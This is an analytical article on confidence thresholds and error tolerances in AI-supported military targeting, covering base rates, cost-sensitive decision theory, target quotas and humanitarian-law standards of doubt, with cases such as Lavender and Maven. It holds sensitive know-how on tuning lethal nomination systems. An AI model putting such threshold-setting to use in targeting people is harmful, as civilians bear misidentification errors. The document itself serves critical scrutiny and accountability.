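# Confidence Thresholds and Error Tolerances in AI-Supported Military Targeting

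## What a targeting threshold is and which decisions it fixes in advance

Armed forces use software to help them decide whom and what to attack. Much of it is decision-support software, which recommends targets or actions to people who formally decide, whereas an autonomous weapon selects and strikes a target with no further human step. Many targeting systems give each person or object a number for how strongly it resembles a target, and flag it as a possible target if that number is at or above a threshold. People choose the threshold before any name appears on a list, and they also choose what counts as a target and how many mistakes they will accept. An officer who later approves a strike works within these choices. People disagree about how much of the decision to kill these choices already determine, and about who should have the authority to make them.

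*Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional illustrated story from Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, describes an army whose software rates a town's residents from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to belong to the opposing army. The software classes everyone at seven or above as a member. A 30-year-old man called Christo scores seven, so he is classed as an enemy, which would not have happened with a cut-off of eight. The analyst on shift has three minutes to review the evidence, skips part of it and confirms the rating. The command quickly signs off and sends a surveillance drone. The analyst and the command both make a decision about Christo, but neither chooses the cut-off in the story.

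### How data become a score and a score becomes a list

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories. Older classifiers followed rules that programmers wrote, while a machine-learning classifier builds its own rules from examples that people have labelled. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, Arthur Holland Michel's 2024 report for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), gives the example of a classifier that recognises a missile by measuring how closely an object matches the things labelled "missile" in its training data. That measure is the classifier score.

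In *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, the legal scholar Renato Wolf (2025) separates the features that make someone a lawful target from the "proxy features" that tend to go with them. A soldier is a lawful target because he belongs to the enemy's armed forces, and his uniform is a proxy for that. Where fighters wear no uniform, software has to combine many weak signs. In Wolf's hypothetical example, a person who shows all ten signs has a 90 percent probability of being a fighter. With nine signs, the probability is perhaps 80 or 75 percent, depending on which one is missing, and with eight it is 70 percent. A sign that suggests the person is not a fighter can lower the probability to 0.1 percent.

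Wolf's figures assume that the score is a true probability. This requires the scores to be calibrated, meaning that, for example, about 90 percent of the cases scored at 90 percent are what the score indicates. Checking calibration requires ground truth, which is reliable knowledge of what each person or object really was. Without that check, a rating from 1 to 100 only ranks people by suspicion, and its users can't know how many people at any given level are fighters. Holland Michel calls confidence scores "an imperfect metric" of whether a prediction is true in the case at hand.

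The threshold then cuts the ranking in two. In Wolf's example, people who match the full set of signs are targets 99 times in 100, but only half of all real targets match the full set. An army that requires a full match wrongly flags few people but misses half the fighters. If it accepts a 90 percent match, it finds more fighters but also flags more civilians. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake only by increasing the other, though a better classifier can reduce both.

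### The four outcomes and the rates that people confuse

Every scored case ends in one of four ways.

| | Software flags the case | Software does not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| **A real target** | Right flag (true positive) | Miss (false negative) |
| **Not a target** | Wrong flag (false positive) | Right rejection (true negative) |

The same table serves for any yes-or-no alarm; *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026) applies it to a coalition that must decide whether to retaliate for a suspected attack. Several rates come out of it, and they differ in what they divide by:

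- The false positive rate is the share of all non-targets that the software wrongly flags.
- The false discovery rate is the share of all flagged cases that are wrong.
- The miss rate is the share of real targets that the software fails to flag.

The base rate, the share of real targets among everyone scored, is a property of the population rather than the software.

An invented example shows how much the false positive rate and the false discovery rate can differ. A system scores 10,000 people. It misses 10 percent of real targets and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. The left column below shows the results for a town with 100 fighters, and the right column shows them for a town with 2,000.

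| | Base rate 1 percent | Base rate 20 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Right flags | 90 | 1,800 |
| Misses | 10 | 200 |
| Wrong flags | 99 | 80 |
| False positive rate | 1 percent | 1 percent |
| False discovery rate | 52 percent | 4 percent |

Nothing about the software or its threshold changed between the columns. In the first town, though, more than half the people on the list are not fighters, because 1 percent of 9,900 civilians is a larger number than 90 percent of 100 fighters. With b for the base rate, f for the false positive rate and m for the miss rate, the relation is:

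false discovery rate = f(1 − b) / [f(1 − b) + (1 − m)b]

Even careful writers mix up the two rates. Wolf defines the "rate of false positives" as a share of non-targets but later illustrates it with two wrong cases in ten flagged ones, which is a false discovery rate. If a commander hears that a system has "1 percent false positives", its list of targets could be 1 percent wrong or mostly wrong, and the commander would need the base rate to tell which.

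### From a nomination to a strike

The first setting, chosen before any data is involved, is the target-category definition, which specifies the class of people or objects an army may attack, such as the active members of a certain armed group. International humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, limits that choice and requires that a person be considered a civilian in case of doubt. In a machine-learning system, the definition depends on both a written rule and the labelled examples used for training, and the two can diverge. Human Rights Watch (2024) describes a 2023 presentation in which an Israeli intelligence officer explained a tool that starts from people already suspected of links to a militant group and searches the general population for others with similar characteristics. Israel has banned Palestinian human rights organisations in the West Bank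 as terrorist groups and detained people for membership alone. Human Rights Watch argues that if definitions that broad guided the labelling, the software's output would carry the same bias. The software would then be trained to find associates, even if the written rule covered only fighters.

The software then gathers data, computes scores and applies the threshold, which is the second setting, to produce a list of candidates. According to reports that Human Rights Watch cites, Israeli officers set the threshold for Lavender, a system that rated residents of Gaza.

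An analyst checks the candidates, and Wolf distinguishes two ways to do this. The analyst can use some of the same data to judge whether the proposal seems plausible, or can apply a test that the software did not use. Both checks are meant to catch wrong flags, and the detection rate is the share of wrong flags that the analyst catches. A candidate that passes becomes a formal nomination. The Jerusalem Post, citing the *Washington Post*, reports that the Israeli military stores analyst-vetted recommendations in a "target bank."

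Legal advice and the commander's approval follow nomination. In a public statement it has since updated, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) says that an authorised intelligence officer must approve what the analyst identified, other professionals contribute assessments, and an operational commander decides after weighing legal, humanitarian and operational considerations. Each strike also requires its own estimate of civilian harm. In the United States, the later steps also run partly through software. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) reports that Maven, the Pentagon's main targeting platform, turns a detected threat into a workflow that weighs the available weapons and aircraft and gives a commander options. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), a language model inside Maven ranks targets and drafts a legal justification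 for each strike.

After a target is approved, the army still has to find him, and it can find the wrong man even if the name is correct. Wolf points out that if the army locates him by his telephone or by a face match, that step has its own score, cut-off and wrong matches.

The third setting, error tolerance, is the rate of mistakes an organisation accepts in advance. Somebody applies it when declaring the system fit for use based on test results, and somebody applies it again, perhaps without calling it that, when deciding how many analysts and minutes each name will get. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the London defence institute RUSI, relays a claim that the IDF considered it tolerable for Lavender to misidentify about 10 percent of those it flagged, and finds no indication of a process for correcting the model during operations.

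The European Institute of the Mediterranean's yearbook, IEMed (2025), rightly lists "a high tolerance for model error" and a low threshold as separate concerns. With the same threshold in both of the towns above, an army that accepts 5 percent wrong names meets its standard in the second town, but its error rate in the first is ten times its tolerance. The base rate also changes as fighters disperse and civilians flee and return, so an army has to keep measuring its error rate and sometimes reset the threshold to stay within its tolerance. This requires change control, meaning rules on who may alter a system's settings, after what tests, and with what record.

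### How much is left for the approver

The claim that the settings determine the decision to attack has a strong and a weak version. On the strong version, whoever defined the category, chose the threshold and accepted the error rate has already made the lethal judgement, because those choices settle what sort of person will be attacked and roughly how many people will be attacked wrongly. Approval then adds little. On the weak version, the approver still makes a real judgement, but the settings limit what he can see and correct.

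Some people regard something close to the strong version as good design. *Designing Lethal Decisions*, an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, proposes that operators stop serving as "a last-minute override on individual targeting decisions" and instead watch for signs that the whole system is drifting or failing. If an army took that advice, no one at the end of the chain would judge the individual target, and any human judgement about that target would have to be built into the system's settings.

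A reviewer sees only the people the software flagged, so he can strike out a wrong name but cannot add a missed one or see how the list would look at a stricter threshold. Holland Michel adds, in the ICRC report, that when one system merges detection, analysis and planning into a single output, the human role can shrink to accepting or refusing a plan. In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), the reporter Katrina Manson describes a similar case in the US Army, where a targeter who began as a sceptic ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little view of why the machine had flagged each target. In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reports that critics at a Washington hearing in September made a similar complaint about speed. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop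 Saying "AI"*, worry less about speed than about the temptation to offload the weighty task of deciding who might live or die onto a system that nominates targets, even when the decision formally remains with people.

The opposing view is that a threshold only sorts leads. The IDF says that its tools direct analysts to information worth examining, that they cannot be the sole basis for identifying a target, and that being listed in the Lavender database does not make a person a target. On this view, a low threshold takes up analysts' time but does not harm civilians. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), an essay on the international law blog Opinio Juris, accepts that such output might be a useful start if the army employed enough analysts to examine every location and person the systems recommended. Wolf also sees no intrinsic reason why software should produce more false positives than a purely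 human method.

Much of this dispute depends on the detection rate, the share of wrong names that reviewers catch. In the town with 100 fighters, the software flagged 189 people, 99 of them wrongly. If reviewers catch 89 of the 99 and reject no real fighter, the commander receives 100 names, of which 10 are wrong, and the threshold did roughly what the IDF describes. If they catch only 10, he receives 179 names, half of them wrong, and whoever set the threshold came close to choosing who would die. The IDF's statement sets out a duty to review but gives no figure for how often review finds a mistake. Even a diligent reviewer will tend to pass a wrong name if the category itself is too broad and he applies the same definition as the people who labelled the examples, because the name will look right to him. Opinio Juris' *Beyond Anthropic’s Red Line* (2026) therefore seems justified in doubting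 that having a human authoriser is a sufficient safeguard on its own.

### What kinds of evidence exist

Secrecy leaves each kind of evidence incomplete. Official documents describe procedures but rarely performance, and the Pentagon and Palantir, Maven's main contractor, declined to comment to Newsmax on how the system had performed in the war with Iran. Leaked figures are usually published without the test conditions needed to interpret them. Testimony from serving officers is the most detailed source on actual thresholds, but the officers are anonymous, and Fortune (2024) said it could not verify their accounts. Legal scholars rely on the same testimony. Wolf bases his analysis on one magazine report while stating that he does not imply the systems were used as reported. Wood and colleagues acknowledge relying on "educated guesswork" where systems are classified.

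Outsiders can count the deaths from a military campaign. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) analysed early American use of AI targeting in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced civilian harm. But casualty counts alone cannot separate the effect of a threshold from the effects of new orders or a faster campaign. Experiments on human reviewers and audits of police or welfare software can measure error directly, though not in war itself.

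Even members of Congress have struggled to learn the basic facts. On 28 February 2026 a Tomahawk missile hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials. More than 120 members of the US House of Representatives asked the Pentagon whether Maven had helped identify the school as a target and, if so, whether a human had verified it. Sources briefed on the preliminary findings blamed outdated intelligence behind the coordinates. If they are right, the fault lay in the data and not in any threshold. As of 24 March, the members were still waiting for an official explanation, Military Times reported.

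## Decision theory: what a threshold says about the cost of each mistake

Anyone who sets a threshold trades wrong flags against misses. Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, provides a formula for setting this trade-off. Banks can use it to decide which card payments to refuse, and doctors use a version of it to decide who should have a biopsy. It also applies to targeting software if the score is a real probability and someone is willing to put the harms of both errors on one scale, but neither condition is easy to meet in war.

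### The cost formula

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, starts from the rule that one should choose the option with the lowest expected cost. Let p be the probability that a person is a real target, C_FP the cost of a wrong flag and C_FN the cost of a miss. Flagging the person is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Leaving him off the list is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is p × C_FN. Flagging is the better choice, or at least no worse, when

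(1 − p) × C_FP ≤ p × C_FN

which rearranges to

p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The right-hand side is the threshold. It stays the same if both mistakes become ten times as bad, so an army only has to decide how bad one mistake is compared with the other. Conversely, a threshold t implies that a wrong flag is t / (1 − t) times as bad as a miss.

| Threshold | What it implies |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | A miss is 9 times as bad as a wrong flag |
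| 0.5 | The two are equally bad |
| 0.8 | A wrong flag is 4 times as bad as a miss |
| 0.9 | A wrong flag is 9 times as bad as a miss |
| 0.99 | A wrong flag is 99 times as bad as a miss |

Medical researchers use a patient's threshold to infer how he weighs one mistake against the other. In *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests*, Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008) give the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20 percent. This implies that he regards a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Vickers and colleagues doubt that many men would wait for a 50 percent risk, which would imply that they considered the two mistakes equally bad. In this example the patient chooses the threshold and bears both harms, whereas a civilian whom software wrongly flags has no part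 in choosing the threshold.

The formula sets no lower limit on p. Elkan points out that it can be rational to refuse a large credit card payment that is most likely genuine, because the loss from fraud would far outweigh the annoyance to a customer. By the same arithmetic, an army that regarded a miss as nine times as bad as a wrong flag would flag people who had a 90 percent chance of not being fighters.

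A ratio can also arise by default. In scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, a two-way classifier that outputs probabilities uses a cut-off of 0.5 unless the developer changes it. A developer who keeps this default treats the two mistakes as equally bad, perhaps without noticing. Scikit-learn's *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning* warns that the default is "most likely not optimal".

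### What belongs in the two costs

How bad a wrong flag is (C_FP) depends on how often reviewers catch the error, because a wrong flag that is caught wastes only a few minutes of an analyst's time. Suppose that reviewers catch 90 percent of wrong flags and never reject a real fighter, and that the time they spend is ignored. Only one wrong flag in ten then leads to a wrong strike, so a threshold of 0.5 implies that a wrong strike is ten times as bad as a miss. If reviewers catch only 10 percent, the same threshold implies that a wrong strike is only slightly worse than a miss. Outsiders therefore can't work out how an army weighs the two mistakes from its threshold alone.

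This is also why a low threshold can make sense in other fields. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) applies the same formula to software that alerts computer security staff to possible attacks, and adds a rule for passing on very uncertain alerts just below the threshold. A false alarm there means somebody has to look at a log file. The IDF could defend a low threshold on the same grounds if its analysts catch most of the mistakes.

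A correct strike can also do harm, which raises the threshold. Suppose, in arbitrary units, that bombing a civilian in his home does 10 units of harm and leaving a fighter alone does 5. The threshold is 10/15, or 0.67. Now suppose that bombing the fighter in his home also does 4 units of harm to his family. Leaving him alone is then only 1 unit worse than bombing him, and the threshold rises to 10/11, or 0.91. If the harm to the family exceeded 5 units, the army should not bomb him at home, however sure it was of his identity. Elkan notes more generally that if a correct positive does more harm than a miss, it is best never to predict a positive.

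The loss from a mistake also varies from case to case. In Elkan's example, a bank that approves a fraudulent payment loses the amount of that payment, so the right threshold depends on the size of the transaction. An army that applies one threshold to everybody treats missing a brigade commander as no worse than missing a night guard. If it varied the threshold by the formula, it would accept weaker evidence of identity for the commander, and a civilian who resembled a commander would be at greater risk than one who resembled a guard.

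### Two thresholds and the people between them

An invented example shows how quickly a target list can become less accurate as it grows. Software scores 1,000,000 people, of whom 20,000 are fighters. Threshold A identifies half the fighters and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else. Threshold B, which is lower, identifies 80 percent of the fighters and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else.

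| | Threshold A | Threshold B |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters flagged | 10,000 | 16,000 |
| Fighters missed | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| Other people flagged | 980 | 9,800 |
| Total flagged | 10,980 | 25,800 |
| False discovery rate | 8.9 percent | 38 percent |
| Accuracy | 98.9 percent | 98.6 percent |

Moving from A to B adds 14,820 people to the list, and 8,820 of them, or 60 percent, are not fighters. The overall error rate for list B obscures this. It is 38 percent because the list also includes the 10,980 names from list A, which are more often correct. If the software ranks people correctly, more than 60 percent of those who score just above B are not fighters.

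A list's average accuracy can make a bad decision look good. Suppose a commander thinks a wrong flag and a miss are equally bad. List B contains 16,000 fighters and 9,800 wrong flags, so by his standard it is better than no list. But moving from A to B added 6,000 fighters and 8,820 wrong flags, so he should have stopped at A. To justify choosing B over A, he would have to consider a miss about one and a half times as bad as a wrong flag.

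Scientists face the same problem when they pick promising results out of thousands of candidates. Soloff, Xiang and Fithian (2022), in *The edge of discovery*, simulated a standard method that holds the average share of false results on a list to 5 percent. In some settings, the last result to make the list was false more than 30 percent of the time. They also show that if someone considers a false result nine times as bad as a true result is good, they gain nothing from a list with 10 percent errors, because each false result cancels out nine true ones. The error tolerance reported for Lavender was also 10 percent. An army that finds such a list worth having must therefore regard a wrong flag as less than nine times as bad as a miss. This applies to the software's list of names before any review.

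A confidence threshold differs from an error rate even when the scores are perfectly calibrated, because the threshold is the lowest score allowed on the list, while the error rate describes the whole list. *An Open-Source Tool for Mapping War Destruction at Scale in Ukraine* (2024) aimed for 90 percent of the places its software marked as destroyed to be truly destroyed. A threshold of 0.655 achieved this on the test data, and the software then found 46.5 percent of the destruction. A reader who saw only the threshold might have guessed that a third of the marked places were wrong, when the figure was a tenth.

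Accuracy, the share of all cases that the software classifies correctly, is even less informative. Lists A and B differ in accuracy by 0.3 percentage points, and software that flagged nobody would still score 98 percent. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, prove that ranking classifiers by accuracy treats the two kinds of mistake as equally bad. They used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three conferences in 2024, and accuracy was the most common measure at two of them.

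### Capping one kind of mistake

Some statisticians prefer a method that does not require a cost for each mistake. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson developed it for hypothesis tests around 1930. The user caps one error rate and makes the other as low as the cap allows. An army might cap the false positive rate at 0.1 percent and identify as many fighters as it can within that limit. In the example, this leads to threshold A. Feng, Zhou and Tong (2020), in *Imbalanced classification*, recommend the method to people who need an explicit limit on one error, which the cost formula does not provide.

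Someone still has to choose the cap. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) describes the usual figure in hypothesis testing, 0.05, as a longstanding convention. In the example of a million people, a 5 percent cap would permit 49,000 wrong flags, more than twice the number of fighters. Software that meets the cap in a test can also exceed it in use. Feng and colleagues warn that when developers tune the error in their sample to the permitted level, the true error has a real chance of being higher. Developers who want a reliable limit have to set a stricter threshold than the sample suggests.

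The cost formula applies to this method too. Feng and colleagues show that the best rule under a cap on the false positive rate is again a cut-off on the probability p, and any such cut-off implies a ratio of costs. That ratio changes with the population. A fixed false positive rate requires the same strength of evidence everywhere, but the same evidence makes a person less likely to be a fighter where fighters are rare. If an army applies one cap in a town where 20 percent of people are fighters and in another where 1 percent are, it implicitly gives a wrong flag about 25 times as much weight, relative to a miss, in the first town as in the second.

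An army could instead cap the share of wrong names on the list, but this protects civilians poorly where most people are fighters. If the software flags everyone on a base with 900 soldiers and 100 civilian workers, only 10 percent of the names are wrong, but it has flagged every civilian. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (Rava and Gang, 2026) makes the same point about disease screening, where a test can label a large share of healthy people as ill even when few of the people who test positive are healthy.

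Rava and Gang propose leaving uncertain cases undecided. Their method uses two thresholds and classifies only the people above the upper one or below the lower one. They tried it on American data about reoffending, with a limit of 25 percent for each kind of error. The ordinary Neyman-Pearson method, which caps only one kind of error and had to classify everybody, generally kept that error below 25 percent, but the other was well above it. Rava and Gang's method typically kept both errors below the limit among the people it classified. In targeting, people between the two thresholds would stay off the list while analysts looked for more evidence. The list would therefore be shorter, which might not satisfy a commander who wants a certain number of targets.

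### What a quota does

Under the cost formula, each person is assessed separately, and the list includes everyone who passes the threshold. A quota fixes the length of the list first. Flores, Schiff and colleagues distinguish independent decisions from decisions under a fixed budget, such as the allocation of intensive-care beds, where a hospital must pick the K patients who rank highest. If an army demands K targets, the software sorts everyone by score and takes the top K. The threshold is then the score of the last person taken, so nobody has chosen the error rate and perhaps nobody knows it.

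In the example, demanding 25,800 names instead of 10,980 produces list B instead of list A and raises the share of wrong names from 8.9 to 38 percent. The officer who asks for the larger number may think he is only asking the analysts to work faster.

A constant quota also becomes more dangerous as the number of fighters falls. Suppose that half the fighters in the example die or leave, so that 10,000 remain among 980,000 other people, and that the software works as well as before. Threshold A now yields only 5,980 names. To get 10,980 again, the army has to lower the threshold to a point between A and B, where the software can identify at most 8,000 fighters. At least 2,980 of the names, or 27 percent, must therefore be wrong, which is three times the original share.

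It makes sense for a hospital to fill all its beds, because leaving one empty helps nobody. An army loses nothing comparable by leaving spare bombs unused, so it could treat its target quota as a maximum. It would then select the highest-ranked people, up to K, but stop earlier if the scores fell below a threshold chosen on other grounds.

### What the category definition does

So far, p has been the probability that a person is a real target. The software instead estimates the probability that a person matches its training labels. If those labels are too broad, testing the software against them will not reveal the error.

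Suppose the army admits 1,000 errors on a list of 10,000 people, but 2,000 of the 9,000 "correct" names belong to police officers or rescue workers who match the label but are civilians in law. The list then contains 3,000 civilians, and the error rate is 30 percent, not 10. Raising the threshold may not help, because these people can score as high as any fighter. If they are as common near the threshold as in the rest of the list, a threshold of 0.9 corresponds to a 70 percent chance that the person is a lawful target, which implies that a wrong flag is only 2.3 times as bad as a miss.

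Broadening the category can even lower the reported error rate. If the army in the example of a million people adds 10,000 civilian police officers to the category, and they then score as high as the fighters, the software at threshold A flags 10,000 fighters, 5,000 police officers and 970 other people. By the army's own labels, 970 of the 15,970 names are wrong, or 6.1 percent, down from 8.9 percent. But the police officers are civilians under the law, so the legal error rate is 37 percent, or 5,970 names. Outsiders therefore learn very little from an error rate if the army doesn't also report how it defines the category.

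### Scores that are not probabilities

Many scores are not calibrated, so they cannot go straight into the cost formula. Elkan notes that naive Bayes, a simple and common type of classifier, tends to give estimates that are too close to 0 or 1 while still ranking cases in roughly the right order. He advises developers to test which score corresponds to the probability they want. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, add that scores only need to be accurate enough that people above the cut-off are more likely to be real targets than the threshold requires and people below it are less likely. This is easier than calibrating every score, but developers still need to know whether people near the cut-off were real targets, and those are the ambiguous cases.

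The formula can give badly wrong results when the training data differ from the population. As Flores, Smith and colleagues note, developers often train medical models on a more even mix of sick and healthy people than the models are used on. Suppose developers train targeting software on equal numbers of fighters and civilians. A score of 0.9 then means odds of 9 to 1 that a person is a fighter. In a population where only 2 percent are fighters, the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 49, a probability of about 16 percent. An officer who sets the cut-off at 0.9, intending to treat a wrong flag as nine times as bad as a miss, is in fact treating a miss as more than five times as bad as a wrong flag.

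Elkan gives a formula that corrects for a change in the base rate, but it assumes that the data on fighters and the data on civilians each follow the same patterns as in training. In a war, civilians flee and share telephones, and fighters change their habits to avoid detection, so correcting for the base rate alone would not be enough.

### Whether anyone can weigh the two harms

Even with perfect probabilities, someone has to compare the death of a civilian with the escape of a fighter. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that assigning the costs is "sometimes difficult or immoral" and that experts often cannot supply them. Elkan answers part of this by noting that a cost can be wasted time or the severity of an illness instead of money. The two outcomes still have to be measured on a common scale.

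The formula can be used even when the ratio is uncertain. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) is about whether to offer a donated kidney to patients in the usual order or out of sequence. Its main results assume that one kind of mistake is half as bad as the other, which gives a threshold of two-thirds. The researchers also specified in advance a range of ratios from 0.1 to 9, over which the threshold falls from 0.91 to 0.1. An army could likewise calculate its list under several ratios and show the people responsible how much the list depends on the ratio.

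Another objection is that nobody may trade civilian lives for any amount of military gain. If that makes a wrong flag infinitely bad, the threshold becomes 1, and an army could flag only people it was certain about. No classifier offers certainty, so on this view armies should not use one to nominate people at all. A less demanding version sets a minimum probability below which an army may not attack anyone, however much it would gain. The legal presumption of civilian status in case of doubt might work this way.

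Such a minimum is also a threshold, but it stays fixed when a fighter becomes more valuable as a target, whereas the cost formula lowers the threshold for him. The difference is visible in records of the settings. If an army lowers its threshold whenever commanders want more targets, it is trading one harm against the other, even if its officers sincerely say they never would.

Defenders of the formula can answer that a threshold implies a ratio even when nobody states one. Any threshold between 0 and 1 produces the same list as some ratio of costs would, and the people on the list face the same risk whether or not anyone worked the ratio out. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) describes a civilian parallel, a bail system in Wisconsin in which a fixed formula combines scores for an arrested person's risks with factors such as the jurisdiction's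 resources and its tolerance for misbehaviour. The judge receives a recommendation for or against cash bail that already includes somebody else's tolerance.

This answer is right about what a threshold does, but it does not show what anyone intended. An officer who copied 0.9 from a manual has not judged that a civilian's life is worth nine missed fighters, and if the scores are poorly calibrated, the actual ratio differs from the one he appears to have chosen. The counts on either side of a proposed change are easier to argue about than the ratio. Moving the setting in the example from A to B flags 6,000 more fighters but adds 8,820 wrong flags. A legal adviser or a parliament could ask whoever makes that change to defend it without anyone having to put a value on a life.

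## Legal analysis: whether an army may accept a known rate of misidentification

International humanitarian law sets no numerical limit on how often an army may mistake a civilian for a target. Its rules on doubt and on checking targets, drafted in the 1970s, concern the person or building that an army is about to attack, whereas an error tolerance concerns a whole list of potential targets. Lawyers therefore have to work out whether an army may attack the people on a list when it knows that some of them are civilians but doesn't know which.

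### The rules on doubt and checking

Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It bans attacks on civilians, except those who take a direct part in the fighting, and then only while they do so. These provisions deal with uncertainty:

- Article 50(1): an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must consider him one.
- Article 52(3): in case of doubt, an attacker must presume that a building with a normal civilian purpose, such as a home, a school or a place of worship, is not contributing to military action.
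- Article 57(2)(a)(i): those who plan or decide upon an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that its targets are neither civilians nor civilian objects.

An army must make the effort Article 57 requires to reduce its doubt, and then handle any doubt that remains as Articles 50 and 52 require.

Neither the United States nor Israel has joined the treaty, so for them the argument is about customary law, which arises from state practice and binds states without a treaty. Wolf thinks the duty to verify is probably customary, both in wars between states and in wars with armed groups. The presumption of civilian status is less settled. *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (Schmitt and Schauss, 2019) reports that the experts who wrote the Tallinn Manual 2.0, a restatement of the law on cyber operations, accepted the presumption as custom for persons but could not agree about objects.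 NATO's 2016 targeting doctrine recognised it for objects but not for persons.

The 2016 edition of the US Law of War Manual denied that either presumption was customary law, although it forbade attacks based on "merely hypothetical or speculative considerations". Schmitt and Schauss think the denial was wrong. In *The use of facial recognition for targeting under international law*, Rosenzweig and Pacholska (2025) note that the Pentagon's July 2023 revision of the manual refers to taking feasible precautions and drops the word "everything". The commentary they cite, by Kobi Leins and Helen Durham, links the revision to automation and the presumption of civilian status, so the 2016 edition is not a reliable guide to the current American position.

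An army must also decide what makes someone a lawful target before it can judge how certain it is that he is one. Many states and scholars, Schmitt and Schauss among them, hold that an army may attack any member of an organised armed group. The ICRC would limit this to members with a "continuous combat function", a lasting role in the fighting. On the ICRC's view, software trained to find all members would flag some civilians even if it made no errors. A civilian outside the group loses his protection only while he takes part in hostilities, and a score built from months of telephone records cannot show whether he is doing so now.

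### How much doubt protects a person

The treaty does not define "doubt". Delegates rejected an Australian proposal to presume that a person was a civilian until his status was "otherwise established". They also rejected a Belgian and British proposal to keep the presumption until there were reasonable grounds to suppose that he was about to commit a hostile act. Few dispute that an attacker must not act on speculation but does not need absolute certainty.

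Between those extremes, the strictest common reading is that any reasonable doubt protects the person. The HPCR Manual, an expert restatement of the law on air and missile warfare, comes close to this by applying the presumption when the doubt would make a reasonable attacker in similar circumstances hold back. This test is partly circular, because the dispute is about when a reasonable attacker should hold back.

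Britain's military manual gives a person the benefit of the doubt only if "substantial doubt" remains after the commander has assessed the information available to him from all sources. The manual adds that this rule does not override his duty to protect his troops or preserve the military situation. France made a similar reservation when it ratified the treaty.

According to the ICRC's 2009 guidance, the standard must reflect "the level of certainty that can reasonably be achieved in the circumstances". Relevant circumstances include the intelligence available, the urgency of the situation and the harm a mistake would do to the attacker's own forces or to civilians.

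None of these readings specifies a percentage. A reasonable-doubt test would probably prohibit attacking a man with a 10 percent chance of being a civilian, if the attacker knew the figure. Under the British test, lawyers could argue either way. Under the ICRC's, it would matter whether he was running towards a checkpoint or asleep at home.

Some armies have set stricter standards as policy. American rules in Iraq and Afghanistan required "positive identification", defined as reasonable certainty that a target was legitimate. In 2013 the White House required "near certainty" for counterterrorism strikes outside areas of active hostilities. Schmitt and Schauss deny that such policies show what the law requires, but the policies do show that a government can adopt a demanding written standard.

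### A standard that varies with the stakes

Several scholars would let the required certainty vary. Geoffrey Corn, as Schmitt and Schauss summarise him, borrows the tiers of American search law. He would accept reasonable suspicion for attacks on enemy soldiers and equipment in a conventional war, but would require a preponderance of evidence, meaning more likely than not, before an attack on a civilian who takes part in hostilities. If the preponderance standard applied to everyone on a target list, an army could lawfully attack them all even if nearly half were misidentified, as long as each person was slightly more likely than not to be a fighter.

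In the same summary, Adil Haque sets a higher minimum, requiring an attacker to be reasonably convinced that a person is a combatant, on evidence that clearly outweighs the evidence against. Above this minimum, the required certainty rises quickly as the target's military value falls, because Haque considers it worse to kill an innocent person than to spare a dangerous one. Reasonable belief might be enough to attack an insurgent leader if the attacker could not wait for better information. The attacker might need near-certainty to target a member of the group who only did minor administrative work.

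Schmitt and Schauss reject Corn's fixed tiers, and they object that Haque imports moral philosophy into the law. In their own approach, an attacker may accept more uncertainty the more valuable the target is. They express this as an inequality:

V<sub>DE</sub> × P<sub>DE</sub> > V<sub>UH</sub> × P<sub>UH</sub>

V<sub>DE</sub> is the value of the military effect the attacker wants, and P<sub>DE</sub> is the probability of achieving it. V<sub>UH</sub> is the weight given to unintended harm, and P<sub>UH</sub> is the probability of causing it. P<sub>DE</sub> is the product of three factors: the probability that the attacker has identified the target correctly, the probability that the strike kills him, and N, the degree to which his death would produce that effect. P<sub>UH</sub> is the probability of misidentification multiplied by the probability that the strike kills.

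When the target is a person, the probability that the strike kills him is usually the same on both sides and cancels out. If p is the probability that he is a fighter, the rest rearranges to

p > V<sub>UH</sub> / (V<sub>UH</sub> + V<sub>DE</sub> × N)

This has the same form as the cost formula from decision theory, with the value of the attack replacing the cost of a miss. Suppose killing a civilian counts as 9 units of harm and killing an ordinary fighter as 1 unit of gain, so N is 1. The attacker then needs to be more than 90 percent sure the target is a fighter. If the group would soon replace the fighter, so that N is 0.5, he needs to be about 95 percent sure. The threshold falls to 50 percent for a commander worth 9 units and to 10 percent for one worth 81.

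Schmitt and Schauss warn against using the formula mechanically and say that nobody can measure these values precisely. The last example still shows a weakness in the idea, because the inequality does not prevent an attack on a man who is probably a civilian. Only the separate ban on speculation would protect him.

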